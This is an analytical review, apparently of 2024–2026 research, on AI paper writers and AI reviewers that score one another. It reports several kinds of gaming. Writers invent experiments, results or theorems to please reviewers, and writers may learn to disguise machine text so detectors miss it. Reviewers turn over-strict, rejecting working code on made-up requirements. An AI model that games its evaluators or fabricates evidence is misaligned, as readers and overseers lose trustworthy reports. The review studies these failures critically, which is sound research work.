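Repeating the comparison properly may be affordable. In another paper-reviewing experiment, GPT-5.5 edited the programs while Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger open model, reviewed papers during the search. The final tests used GPT-5.5 again. According to the University of Cambridge, this setup approached the performance of GPT-5.5 alone at about a thirteenth of the search cost. The main results come from a single Red Queen run, so several cheap runs with the pool and several without would be more informative than one longer run. The researchers call the work preliminary.

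### How much the writers gained

Iacob and colleagues average the four reviewers' acceptance rates to summarize the writers' progress. The average is 21.8% for the baseline writer, 38.8% for the early writer and 40.5% for the late writer, or 1.86 times the baseline. The late writer's lead over the baseline is far larger than the margins of error of four to five points.

One of the four reviewers, the pool-selected one, comes from the same run as the winning writers. Without it, the average acceptance rate is 25.7% for the baseline writer and 43.7% for the late writer, a ratio of 1.70, so the gain doesn't depend on the system reviewing its own papers. The size of the ratio does depend on which reviewers are included. Leaving out DGM-H lowers it to 1.63, and leaving out HGM-H raises it to 3.3, because HGM-H already accepted most of the baseline writer's papers.

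The four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same 100 papers, so their average of 40.5% is not a meaningful estimate of how many are good. The more solid finding is that all four accepted more papers from the late writer than from the baseline writer, although the increase from one paper to five for The AI Scientist's prompt could be chance. All four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, as do the writers, so any bias GPT-5.5 has toward a certain kind of paper could affect the whole panel, which the paper's first version called "diverse".

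The baseline was also easy to beat. Its fixed reviewer used The AI Scientist's prompt and accepted only 1% of the finished writer's papers. A writer with a 1% chance of acceptance has about a 60% chance of getting none of its first 50 papers accepted, so the search had little information for distinguishing slightly better writers from slightly worse ones. The comparison shows that a writer does better with an informative reviewer than with one that rejects nearly everything. It doesn't show that the reviewer has to evolve, let alone be rewarded for rejecting papers. A fixed reviewer of moderate strictness, such as DGM-H, would have made a stronger baseline.

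Most of the gain came early. The early writer took about as many tokens to find as the baseline writer (44.6 million against 42.5 million) and already averaged 38.8%. Reaching 40.5% took five times as many tokens in total, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The early writer may also predate the pool-selected reviewer. Iacob and colleagues call both the early writer and the displaced reviewer a "generalist", meaning a program chosen for its combined record in both roles. If these are two parts of one program, nearly all of the writers' measured improvement happened before any reviewer had earned a reward for rejecting AI-generated papers.

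Some evidence suggests that new reviewers changed the direction of the search. After each replacement, Iacob and colleagues compared the old and new rankings of programs using a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation settled well below 1, whereas it stayed at 0.90 or higher in the run that kept old scores. They take this as a sign that each new reviewer applied a stricter standard. But a new standard can change the order without being stricter. Deleting scores would also reshuffle the programs somewhat even if the same reviewer judged them again, because each score rests on a limited number of tests. A better control would have been to delete the scores without changing the reviewer.

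### Substance or presentation

The log of edits gives some idea of what made the writers more successful. Of the ten edits it lists on the path to the best writer, seven deal with formatting, length or faulty code. One makes the program try again after unreadable output. Another sets a higher word target and lets the model continue a long paper from exactly where it stopped. A late edit recovers papers that the program would otherwise have lost because the model had wrapped them in extra formatting.

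Such repairs raise the acceptance rate without improving any argument or result, because an unreadable paper counts as a failure. But they can't explain the whole gain. HGM-H accepted 64 of the baseline writer's 100 papers, so at least 64 were readable. DGM-H accepted 12 of the 100, which is at most 19% of the readable ones, and 40% of the late writer's papers. Its acceptance rate among readable papers must therefore have risen. Length and completeness may account for much of that rise, since a paper that breaks off halfway is readable but looks unfinished.

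The other three edits changed the instructions for writing. The first strengthened a nearly empty prompt. A later one told the writer to avoid prose that seeks acceptance, and the last added rules about keeping to "bounded evidence", presumably so that claims would not go beyond the evidence. Both later edits count against the suspicion that the writer only learned to flatter its judge. Avoiding overclaiming improves a paper, even without new experiments. The same edits also changed the reviewing instructions stored in the program, so the editor was revising what a reviewer should demand and how a writer should write at the same time. This is an efficient way to improve papers if the demands are sound, but it can just as efficiently fit papers to a reviewer's checklist.

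The writer ran no experiments, so it had no new evidence to report. Its papers that depend on experiments could therefore improve only in presentation, by becoming clearer, more complete and more careful in their claims. A stricter reviewer that sees only the manuscript can request validation, and the easiest way for this writer to respond was to describe validation it had not done.

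## The same reward on code and proofs, where verdicts can be checked

Iacob and colleagues also used the Red Queen Gödel Machine to improve systems that write code and mathematical proofs, which are easier to check than papers. Hidden tests show whether the code works, and human experts had graded the proofs used as the anchor. Researchers can therefore count how often a harsher reviewer was right in these runs.

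### Judging patches without the tests

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 software tasks from 91 code repositories. Iacob and colleagues note that its tasks are rewritten so that models cannot have memorized them. The coder, an AI system, receives a repository and a description of the desired change, and submits a patch (a set of edits to the files). Tests that the coder never sees determine whether the patch passes.

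The reviewer reads the description and the patch, then accepts or rejects the patch. It can also look through the repository as it was before the patch, but it sees neither the tests nor a reference solution. Its anchor consists of pairs of patches for the same task, one that passed and one that failed. For the failing patch, Iacob and colleagues picked an attempt that was nearly right, passing 91% of the tests on average. Language models wrote all the patches, so a reviewer gains nothing on this anchor by recognizing machine-written work, and if it starts to reject more, it has become either harsher or more discerning.

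The search replaced the reviewer 11 times. Nearly all the reviewers accepted more than 80% of the failing patches, but the last one did not. The table covers 337 patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one judged.

| | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | 89% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Last reviewer | 47% | 19% | 0.64 |

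Balanced accuracy, the average of a reviewer's accuracy on passing and failing patches, is (0.89 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.52 for the earlier reviewers and (0.47 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.64 for the last one. The last reviewer scored higher even though it rejected more than half of the passing patches, because its accuracy was 66 points higher on failing patches and only 42 points lower on passing ones.

Some of this looks like better judgment. Under the model behind d′, if an earlier reviewer had only become stricter, until it accepted 47% of passing patches, it would still have accepted about 40% of failing ones. The last reviewer accepted 19%. But the 66-point drop for failing patches is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12 to 80 points. That interval easily includes the 42-point drop for passing patches, so the reviewer's judgment may have improved less than the table suggests, or the reviewer may only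 have become stricter.

The reviewer's full record is weaker. It judged 1,181 patches during the search, of which 883 passed their tests, and accepted 35.0% of the passing patches and 20.8% of the failing ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.57. It rejected about 574 working patches and 236 broken ones, so about seven in ten of its rejections were wrong. It made about 636 errors in total, whereas accepting every patch would have produced 298. Its strictness is better than accepting everything only if accepting a broken patch does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a working one.

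Some of those rejections may be correct, because a patch can pass its tests and still be faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six AI reviewers judge programs with audited labels. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, false rejections rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, while false acceptances changed little (1.0% to 0.8%). Many of the rejected programs turned out to be defective. Among programs that really were correct, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% with the verdict alone and 5.9% with the explanation and fix. Hidden defects are unlikely to explain most of the 574 rejections on DeepSWE.

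### Why the last reviewer was stricter

The reviewers differed in method as well as strictness. The first ones made a single call to the model. A later one wrote a checklist from the task description before seeing the patch, then inspected the source code in up to three rounds. The last one applied the patch to a scratch copy of the repository, so it could read the resulting code instead of working it out from a list of edits. Better information should improve a reviewer's judgment even without a reward for rejecting.

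*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) separates the effect of evidence from that of suspicion. In one case, a reviewer that saw only the patch missed an omission. With more material but no test results, it caught the omission, but only through a general suspicion that also led it to reject correct patches. When it received a failing test result, it rejected the faulty patch for the right reason, and in that condition it rejected no correct patches in the study's core set.

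The benefit did not extend to every case. On a separate held-out set, the study's full system first tried to settle each case without a language model's verdict, then passed those it could not settle to a weak AI reviewer. Among the cases it decided, the full system rejected 82% of the defective work and 84% of the acceptable work. The weak reviewer's stage caused 19 of the 21 false rejections.

A reviewer with little evidence can still easily find a reason to reject. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) categorizes the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. Some models add requirements the task never stated, or speculate about crashes without evidence. Others treat slow code as wrong code, or say the logic is faulty without giving a counterexample. A reviewer rewarded for rejecting code would be rewarded for all of these as well as for finding real bugs.

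Such a reward probably played no part in the DeepSWE run. Iacob and colleagues describe the rejection pool as an optional addition to the anchor, and they write of the code reviewers that "promotion only checks a reviewer on the anchor." They report no comparison of DeepSWE runs with and without the pool. The last reviewer may therefore have become this harsh without any bonus for rejecting. The anchor itself is a plausible cause, since a reviewer probably has to treat nearly every patch as suspect to catch those with only small faults.

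Reviewers in an earlier coding run became more lenient instead. That run used Polyglot, a set of short programming exercises, and its reviewer's anchor was a set of code changes that human reviewers had accepted or rejected. The search replaced the reviewer three times, and the new instructions narrowed the grounds for rejection. One reviewer was instructed to pass a patch if the evidence was balanced, and a later one was instructed not to "invent blockers from missing project context". Replacing a reviewer can therefore make reviews stricter or more lenient, and a fair test of the pool needs two runs with the same anchor.

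The strict DeepSWE reviewer also did not help produce the best coder. The search found that coder after only three of the 11 replacements, when its reviewers still accepted nearly everything. The coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for the coder from HGM-H, the search with fixed scoring.

### What a pool of accepted patches would contain

The DeepSWE records show what the pool rule would collect. One of the earlier reviewers judged 201 patches, of which 25 failed their tests. It accepted 92% of the passing patches and 92% of the failing ones, or 162 working patches and 23 broken ones. The pool rule would count all 185 as deserving rejection, because it takes everything the displaced reviewer accepted and doesn't remove patches that passed their tests. A successor that rejected the whole pool would be wrong about 88% of the time.

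Let π be the share of good work in the coder's output, and let g and w be the shares of good and bad work that the displaced reviewer accepts. The share of good work in the pool is then

c = π × g / (π × g + (1 − π) × w).

If the reviewer cannot tell good from bad, g equals w and the pool is as good as the coder's output. If it has some judgment, the pool is better than that, and the share of good work in it rises as the reviewer improves. The pool can therefore be mostly bad only if the coder's output is too. The last DeepSWE reviewer accepted about 371 patches, of which 83% worked, compared with 75% of all the patches it judged.

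This matters less for the objective than one might expect. Suppose a new reviewer treats pool items exactly like anchor items of the same quality, and let g and w now be its own acceptance rates. It rejects a share c × (1 − g) + (1 − c) × (1 − w) of the pool. Putting this into the objective from the paper run, which gives half the weight to accepting good anchor items and a quarter each to rejecting bad ones and rejecting the pool, yields

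Q = (1 − c/2) × B + c/4,

where B is the reviewer's balanced accuracy. Whatever the value of c, the new reviewer with the best balanced accuracy gets the highest score. The heavy penalty for rejecting good anchor items exactly offsets the bonus for rejecting good pool items. Good work in the pool weakens the signal instead. With a c of 0.88, an improvement in judgment counts for only 56% of what it would count for if the whole pool were bad.

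The formula doesn't apply to the displaced reviewer, which starts at a disadvantage on its own pool. If the reviewer with the 92% rates repeated its verdicts, it would score 0.92/2 + 0.08/4 + 0 = 0.48. Even a reviewer that always rejects would score 0.50 and replace it.

The formula also fails if a reviewer can tell pool items from anchor items. Telling them apart would be harder on DeepSWE, where language models wrote both, than with papers.

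Nobody knows c for papers. It was probably close to zero for the Red Queen's writer, but with a writer that runs real experiments, it would rise as the writer improved. A developer can exclude working patches from a pool of code by using only the patches that failed their tests, which here were 23 of the 185. People would have to judge a random sample of the papers to estimate c. Fifty papers would be enough to estimate it to within about 14 percentage points, if the judges were reliable.

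### Proofs with human grades

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues published 1,000 solutions by AI models to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7, and the grades fall under four labels: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). Each label covers roughly a quarter of the solutions. A grader that marked everything incorrect would agree with the experts only about a quarter of the time, so it would earn little reward through harshness alone.

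In the first version of their paper, Iacob and colleagues considered a rejection reward unnecessary for proofs. Their grader compares each proof with a reference solution and its steps, so it needs to rely less on how convincing a proof looks. They argued that this leaves little room for self-preference.

The revised paper nevertheless tests the pool on proofs, with Nemotron 3 Ultra as the model. A proof counts as accepted only if the grader awards all 7 points. The comparison includes a "coupled" version of the older Huxley-Gödel search. This version apparently improves the prover (which writes the proofs) and the grader together but never replaces the grader that scores the proofs. The table gives 95% intervals in parentheses.

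| | Grader's agreement with human labels | Prover's score (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.3% (57.6–76.9) | 3.60 (2.55–4.67) |
| Without the pool | 58.8% (47.6–69.8) | 3.14 (2.13–4.20) |
| Grader never replaced | 56.0% (44.7–67.2) | 2.64 (1.74–3.55) |
| Coupled control | 65.7% (55.9–75.1) | 3.05 (2.11–4.04) |

This is the most favorable evidence for the reward. With the pool, agreement was 8.5 points higher, and the average grading error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. A grader that had only become harsher would be unlikely to improve on both measures. The pool may also work better on proofs than on papers because one small gap is enough to deny a proof full marks, and a reference solution helps the grader find it.

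However, the intervals overlap heavily. All four graders marked the same 548 proofs, so comparing them proof by proof could reveal a difference that the separate intervals don't show, but Iacob and colleagues report no such comparison. The intervals also account only for the choice of the 20 problems the proofs came from. They leave out chance in the search, which could have found a better or worse grader on another attempt.

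The coupled control suggests that this luck, or some other difference in setup, matters a good deal. It came within 1.6 points of the full system, apparently without a pool. It also beat the run with a fixed grader by 9.7 points, more than the gap between the runs with and without the pool.

Human graders disagree about proofs as well. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. In some cases the second grader marked a solution incorrect without knowing that a result it cited existed.

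The prover scores are weaker evidence because automated graders produced them. In the main proof run, which used GPT-5.5, the best prover averaged 4.33 points and a hand-designed pipeline averaged 4.07. But one of the three graders had evolved alongside that prover. The other two graders' scores averaged 4.03 for the prover and 4.08 for the pipeline.

The main run's grader improved by becoming more selective about when to be strict. The first major edit added instructions to be "conservative" and to award full marks only for complete, rigorous proofs. A later edit made the grader credit terse proofs and proofs that differed from the reference solution, while still failing proofs with fatal gaps. Iacob and colleagues report that this later edit brought a larger gain than any other edit leading to the best programs in their three GPT-5.5 runs.

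## Writers trained or edited to please an AI reviewer

Iacob and colleagues used their reviewers' verdicts to choose between programs that write papers, and in one side run the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. No person judged those papers. Other developers have used a reviewer's scores to train the model that writes the papers or to edit finished papers, and two of these groups also asked people what they thought of the results.

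### Training a writer on a reviewer's scores

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built an early version of such a loop from models with public weights. They first trained a reviewer, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and their human reviews. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of a paper, in order from the harshest simulated reviewer to the most generous, and then gives a senior reviewer's decision. The paper's score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

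On 782 other submissions, CycleReviewer agreed with the conference's decision 74% of the time, about as often as a single human reviewer (75%). The results for other models imply that roughly half of these papers were accepted, so rejecting every paper would have matched about 50% of the decisions. CycleReviewer also came closer than a single human to the average of the paper's other human scores, missing it by 0.92 points instead of 1.16. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if reviewers' errors are independent, giving every paper the same average score produces a lower squared error than a single human does whenever two humans' scores correlate below 0.5. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.18 at ICLR 2026 in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*.

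The writer, CycleResearcher, first learned from 12,696 published machine-learning papers how to turn a list of references into a full paper. Training against the reviewer then proceeded in rounds:

1. The writer receives the reference list of a recent paper and writes three papers based on it.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the good example and the lowest-scoring one the bad example.
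4. Training makes the good example more likely and the bad one less likely, and the updated writer starts the next round.

The training method, called SimPO, minimizes

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) × log π(y_w) − (β / |y_l|) × log π(y_l) − γ ).

Here y_w is the higher-scoring paper, y_l is the lower-scoring one, |y| is a paper's length, and π(y) is the probability that the writer produces that paper from the given references. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants. The loss is small when the writer favors the higher-scoring paper by clearly more than the margin γ. Weng and colleagues added a second term that directly trains the writer to produce the higher-scoring paper. Without that term, the text became repetitive and the acceptance rate fell from 35% to 12%.

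The reviewer's scores affect this formula only by determining which paper is y_w and which is y_l, so a reviewer that took two points off every paper would train the same writer.

The writer ran no experiments. Weng and colleagues disclose that they had it invent its results to save time. The table shows how the reviewer and human readers scored the papers on a ten-point scale. The two columns cover similar but not always identical sets of papers.

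| | CycleReviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted human papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | – |
| Writer before training against the reviewer | 5.12 | – |
| Writer after training | 5.36 | – |
| Trained writer, best of 100 papers | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Training raised the writer's average score by 0.24 points, enough to put it above the preprints. Generating 100 papers and keeping the one CycleReviewer scored highest added another 1.66 points and put the result far above accepted human papers. Three experts on language models then read papers selected this way and gave them an average score of 4.8, which is 2.2 points below CycleReviewer's score and also below the average ICLR 2024 submission (5.5).

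CycleReviewer scored accepted human papers about 0.7 points lower than people did, so general leniency doesn't explain this gap. It overrated the papers that had been selected for its high scores. Some of that is unavoidable, since the highest of 100 imperfect scores usually belongs to a paper the reviewer has overrated. The experts were also told to look for flaws in the experiments, which may have made them stricter than ordinary reviewers. They read no papers from the untrained writer and no unselected papers, so nobody knows whether training or selection improved the papers for human readers.

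Weng and colleagues warned that a writer could learn to exploit a reviewer that stays fixed, and proposed updating the two together. Two years later, Iacob and colleagues updated both, but by searching over programs instead of training weights. Writers can also deceive reviewers without this training. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents can write unsound papers that AI reviewers accept up to 82% of the time, often even when they flagged integrity problems.

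### Higher scores from rewriting alone

Baumann and colleagues tested how much a paper's score rises when only the text changes. They call an automatic rewrite "paper laundering" when it raises a paper's score from AI reviewers without improving the science. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and had an AI reviewer assess each one. A language model was given the review and rewrote the paper once, and the reviewer then scored the new version. The experiment combined four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for 24 conditions.

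A rewrite cost about 25 cents and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Increases outnumbered decreases with every reviewer. A gain of this size can decide whether a paper is accepted. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, an even smaller difference in scores came with a far higher acceptance rate. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Both rewriting models were also GPT models, so self-preference may have contributed.

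The average paper gained about 23 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and about 10 words of emphasis, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues also compared the two versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts. But one paper had gained an experiment that nobody had run, with made-up accuracy figures, and another a theorem without a proof.

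An AI reviewer can therefore give a paper a higher score after a rewrite adds invented evidence. It is less clear that the whole 0.45-point gain is undeserved, because no human readers compared the versions blind. Careful hedging can improve a paper, and the search by Iacob and colleagues gave its best writer a similar rule about keeping to "bounded evidence". Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewrites add no experiments and that authors are responsible for text they never checked. That is a good reason not to submit such papers, but it doesn't show how readers would rate them.

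### Why the same rewrite pleases several reviewers

Tricks that sway one AI reviewer are more likely to work on others than tricks that sway one human reviewer, because AI reviewers have more in common. Baumann and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each review into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then calculating how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. When they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, human reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.66, while reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from rival companies, reached 0.84.

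Some of this similarity arises because both models followed the same instructions and format. The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 real reviews from ICLR 2026, of which a detector had classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Between reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.486 for the AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the others. Similar wording also doesn't prove that two reviewers reached the same judgment.

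The scores are more direct evidence. On the 60 papers, the two models' scores correlated at 0.49, two humans' scores at 0.14, and an AI score with a human one at 0.15. If the models measured the same quality as people do, with less random error, the correlation between AI and human scores should be about √(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26. The observed 0.15 suggests that the models' scores reflect shared preferences that people don't have, although 60 papers are too few to be sure. If they do, a second AI reviewer is not a fully independent check on the first.

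Baumann and colleagues see a practical drawback in AI reviews, whose scores predict ICLR's decisions less well than human scores do. On papers with at least one review of each kind, human scores reached an AUC of 0.82 and AI scores 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. On papers with at least two of each, the figures were 0.80 and 0.75, less than half the original gap. Part of that original gap probably arose because papers had more human reviews than AI reviews.

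Laundering also made the papers themselves more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

### Revisions that human readers preferred

The APRES system provides the best evidence that pleasing an AI reviewer can also improve a paper. Zhao and colleagues restricted what the system could change, then asked people to compare the versions. The APRES dataset also supplied the human decisions for the Red Queen experiment.

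APRES first searches for a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring papers. One language model proposes criteria and another scores every paper on each one. A statistical model uses the scores to predict how often each paper will be cited in its first year. The search keeps the rubric with the smallest prediction error, modifies it and tests the new version. One rubric found this way has more than 60 criteria, including how clear the problem is and whether the paper has a memorable message.

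The validation therefore concerns citations, not soundness or acceptance. With the best rubric, predictions were off by 1.9 citations on average, compared with about 5.0 for predictions based on human reviewers' scores. These errors are hard to reconcile with the dataset's average of 2.07 citations per paper. If that average holds for the test papers, predicting zero citations for every paper would be off by 2.07 on average. Always predicting the average would be off by at most twice the average, or about 4.1, yet Zhao and colleagues report 5.3 for that method. Perhaps the test papers were cited more often, or the errors and the average are based on different citation counts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unclear how well the rubric predicts citations.

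The rubric has some further support. When a model used reviews based on the rubric to compare papers in pairs, the papers that ranked higher were more likely to have been accepted by the conferences.

In the second stage, a reviewing model scores a paper on the rubric and gives feedback, and a rewriting model proposes local text replacements. The system scores the result and continues from the best version so far, for up to 120 rounds. The rewriting model may change wording, framing and structure, but its instructions forbid changes to findings, and the software blocks edits to tables of results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the scientific content stayed the same, since a small edit could make the description of a method wrong.

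They then showed 364 pairs of original and revised text to people who had a machine-learning PhD or were working toward one, without saying which version was revised. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%), and all three did in 174 (48%). If everyone had chosen at random, all three would have preferred the revision in about 13% of pairs.

This result is far too strong to be due to chance, but it mainly concerns the writing. The guidelines describe the material as excerpts, such as an abstract or an introduction, and tell readers to focus on writing and presentation. They also say that both versions make the same contribution, so readers had little reason to look for claims distorted by the edits.

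The comparison also doesn't show that people preferred the edits because of the rubric. They may have liked any competent edit by a language model, and no reader compared APRES with a version that lacked the rubric. The system's own scores for borderline papers rose by 3.33 points with the rubric and 1.24 without it, but those scores come from the same rubric, so edits made with it have an obvious advantage.

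APRES and paper laundering do much the same thing, and the two studies' findings are compatible because a revision could make a paper both easier to read and less truthful. Baumann and colleagues found false statements in their revisions. Zhao and colleagues didn't systematically check for these, but only they asked readers which text was better. APRES should carry less risk of inventing results because its editing limits keep it from changing them.

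### Revisions with new experiments

A writer that can run experiments can more honestly satisfy a reviewer who asks for evidence. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI system 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 rejected and five borderline accepted, along with their code. The system revised each paper five times. It could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, but could not replace the paper's central idea. An AI reviewer assessed each version without seeing earlier ones, and its comments guided the next revision, except that in the main condition the conference's own reviews guided the first.

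The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Choosing the best revision inflates this gain considerably. In the ten randomly chosen papers for which Vats and colleagues publish full scores, the originals averaged 5.3, the best revisions 6.6 and the final revisions only 5.8. A typical paper's score moved up or down by about a point between revisions. Picking the highest of five scores that vary this much adds about a point even if the paper never improves.

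The average score from Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI reviewer whose comments the writer never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, again for the best revisions. Vats and colleagues take this as a sign that quality really improved. The result does make it less likely that the writer had only learned one reviewer's habits. But AI reviewers may share preferences that people don't have, and no human readers judged these revisions.

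The criticisms that disappeared are more informative than the scores. By the researchers' count, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 complaints about the idea, such as a lack of novelty. If polished prose were enough to satisfy the reviewer, more of the complaints about the idea should have disappeared too.

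One paper's revision was a real improvement because it added evidence that made the claim more modest and more accurate. The original described an attack that makes an image model fail when part of the picture contains a certain pattern. According to the AI reviewer's summary, the revision tested an unaffected model on the same pictures and found that covering part of the image lowered image quality even without the attack. Of the 76% loss in quality, 30 percentage points came from the covering and 46 from the attack.

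The reviewer's persistent objections were mostly well founded. Fourteen of the 17 complaints about ideas that remained at the end cited specific earlier work. Vats and colleagues checked all 23 cited papers and judged that they existed and supported the objections. But in two cases the reviewer had found an earlier preprint of the same paper and complained that the submission added little to it. The researchers counted these objections as valid, but they would be poor grounds for rejection at a conference that allows preprints.

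### Better research or better disguise

How a rejection reward for the reviewer affects the writer depends on how the writer's training uses the reviewer's verdicts. The CycleResearcher loop uses only the order in which the reviewer ranks a writer's papers, so a reviewer that became equally harsh on every paper would not change what the writer learns. A more discerning reviewer would rank the papers more accurately. If the reviewer instead marked down text that sounds machine-written, the writer would be rewarded for disguising its text.

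These last two effects can occur together. Suppose a paper's score is its quality minus a penalty for how machine-written it looks, and the two vary independently among one writer's papers. If quality has a spread of s_Q and the penalty a spread of s_M, the correlation between score and quality is

s_Q / √(s_Q² + s_M²).

If the penalty and quality vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. If the penalty varies twice as much as quality, the correlation falls to 0.45, and high-scoring papers differ from low-scoring ones mostly in style. That could easily happen with a writer that invents all its results, because its papers may differ little in scientific value.

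Disguising a paper is also cheaper than revising it. Laundering a paper cost about 25 cents, while five rounds of revision with experiments cost about $65 and took nine hours on a powerful graphics processor. Weng and colleagues offer a detector as a safeguard against misuse, and it distinguished CycleResearcher's papers from human ones with 98% accuracy. If a reviewer earned its rejection reward by recognizing machine-written papers, a writer trained against it would be rewarded for becoming unrecognizable, which might also defeat the safeguard.

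To find out what a writer has learned, researchers would need two writers with the same training, except that only one writer's reviewer had earned a rejection reward. Four tests could then compare their papers:

| Test | If the reward led to better research | If it led to better disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate soundness without knowing which writer produced a paper | Higher ratings | Similar ratings |
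| Auditors compare the papers with code and experiment logs | Fewer unsupported results | As many as before |
| An editor gives all papers the same style before an AI reviewer scores them | The advantage remains | The advantage disappears |
| A detector not used in training looks for machine-written text | Little change expected | Fewer papers recognized |

The experts would have to rate soundness separately from writing, because readers in the APRES study preferred revisions with no new science. If they compared papers in pairs, about 200 pairs would reliably detect a 60–40 preference. The audit matters most for writers that can invent results, since a fabricated experiment may look sound on the page. The editor in the third test would need both restrictions like those in APRES and a check for added claims, or the test would introduce the same inventions that Baumann and colleagues found.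 The detector is the weakest test by itself, because better writing might also look less machine-made.

Iacob and colleagues could try the third test on the 100 papers they already have from each of two writers, one early and one late. Rewriting them all in one style would take only some calls to a language model. If the late writer's small lead disappeared, its last improvements were probably in style. But this would not isolate the effect of the rejection reward, because the two writers also differ in how long the search had been running.

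## Reviewers rewarded for supported criticism or steady verdicts

Developers can also correct a reviewer that is too lenient without rewarding it for rejecting papers. Some reward it for criticism supported by evidence, and others for keeping its verdict when someone tampers with a paper.

### Likeness to human reviews and traceable citations

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, complain that language models write formulaic reviews and cite papers that don't exist. CycleReviewer learned by imitating human reviews. InternReviewer instead learned by trial and error, searching an index of about 593,000 computer science papers before writing each review. Its reward is the sum of four parts:

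- Likeness, from −2 to 2. A separate scoring model compares the review with one that a person wrote about the same paper.
- Format, up to 1.5. The review needs five sections and a length between 2,000 and 10,000 characters.
- Search, up to 1. One or two searches earn the full amount, while searching more often or not at all brings a penalty.
- Citations, up to 2. The reference list must match the citations in the text, and every reference must appear in the log of the model's searches.

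Su and colleagues call this reward objective because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment of which review is better. When they tried asking a language model, its answers changed from run to run and with the order of the two reviews. But the likeness score also comes from a model, and using it assumes that the human review is good.

The reward doesn't check whether a criticism is true of the paper. The citation check confirms only that the model found the cited work, not that the work supports the criticism, so a false criticism can earn full marks for citations.

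Listing more weaknesses doesn't raise the score by itself, because no part of the reward counts them. A review loses a full point if the list pushes it past 10,000 characters, but padding below that length has no direct penalty. Extra criticisms that the human reviewer didn't make may still lower the likeness score.

Training raised the reported average total reward from about 0 to 4.0. Similarity to human reviews contributed only about 0.3 of that gain, and nearly all the rest came from citations and searching. The share of reviews whose references were all traceable rose from about 9% to 93%, assuming that such reviews score 1 and all others score −1.

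People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones 85% of the time, but they also preferred the untrained model's reviews to human ones 80% of the time and GPT-5.2's 90% of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, the trained model won only one more comparison than the untrained one. Most of GPT-5.2's reviews failed the reference check, so traceable citations can't have mattered much to these readers.

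InternReviewer also gives no rating or verdict. Su and colleagues left ratings out of the training data because the public ratings date from after reviewers' discussion with the authors and may no longer match the first review. The preference for its reviews therefore doesn't show that it can tell which papers to accept.

### Checking criticism against the figures, the literature and the text

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, give the reviewer two extra texts. One describes the paper's figures, and the other assesses its novelty from a search of related work. Language models write both. For each text, the reviewer earns

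(number of sentences that discuss the text and agree with it) / (number of sentences that discuss it),

or nothing if no sentence discusses it. One accurate sentence about the figures therefore earns as much as ten, and a reviewer that rightly disputes a mistaken novelty assessment loses reward. A larger part of the reward adds up scores for nine aspects of the review, including both criticism and praise. During training, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. Rewarding agreement with outside material can thus make a reviewer less critical, which is the opposite of what a lenient reviewer needs.

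*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) comes closer to checking criticism against the paper under review. Its reviewer reads a paper section by section, keeps a log of claims and open questions, and must attach log entries to every strength and weakness it reports. Part of the reviewer's reward is a language model's judgment of how well the paper's content supports the criticism. Two people checked 120 points from its reviews and found that, for 84% of them, the attached log entries supported the point and reported the paper correctly. Many of the failures came from misread tables.

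Well-supported criticism can still leave out the most important fault. In 115 papers with one planted logical error each, ProReviewer reported 27% of the errors, the best result of seven systems. The runner-up reported 21%. ProReviewer had logged some of the other errors but left them out of its final review.

*ActReview* (2026) makes the reward more specific by writing separate requirements for each paper and weakness. It treats feedback that invents content not found in the paper as invalid or severely flawed.

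### Training a reviewer to ignore tampering

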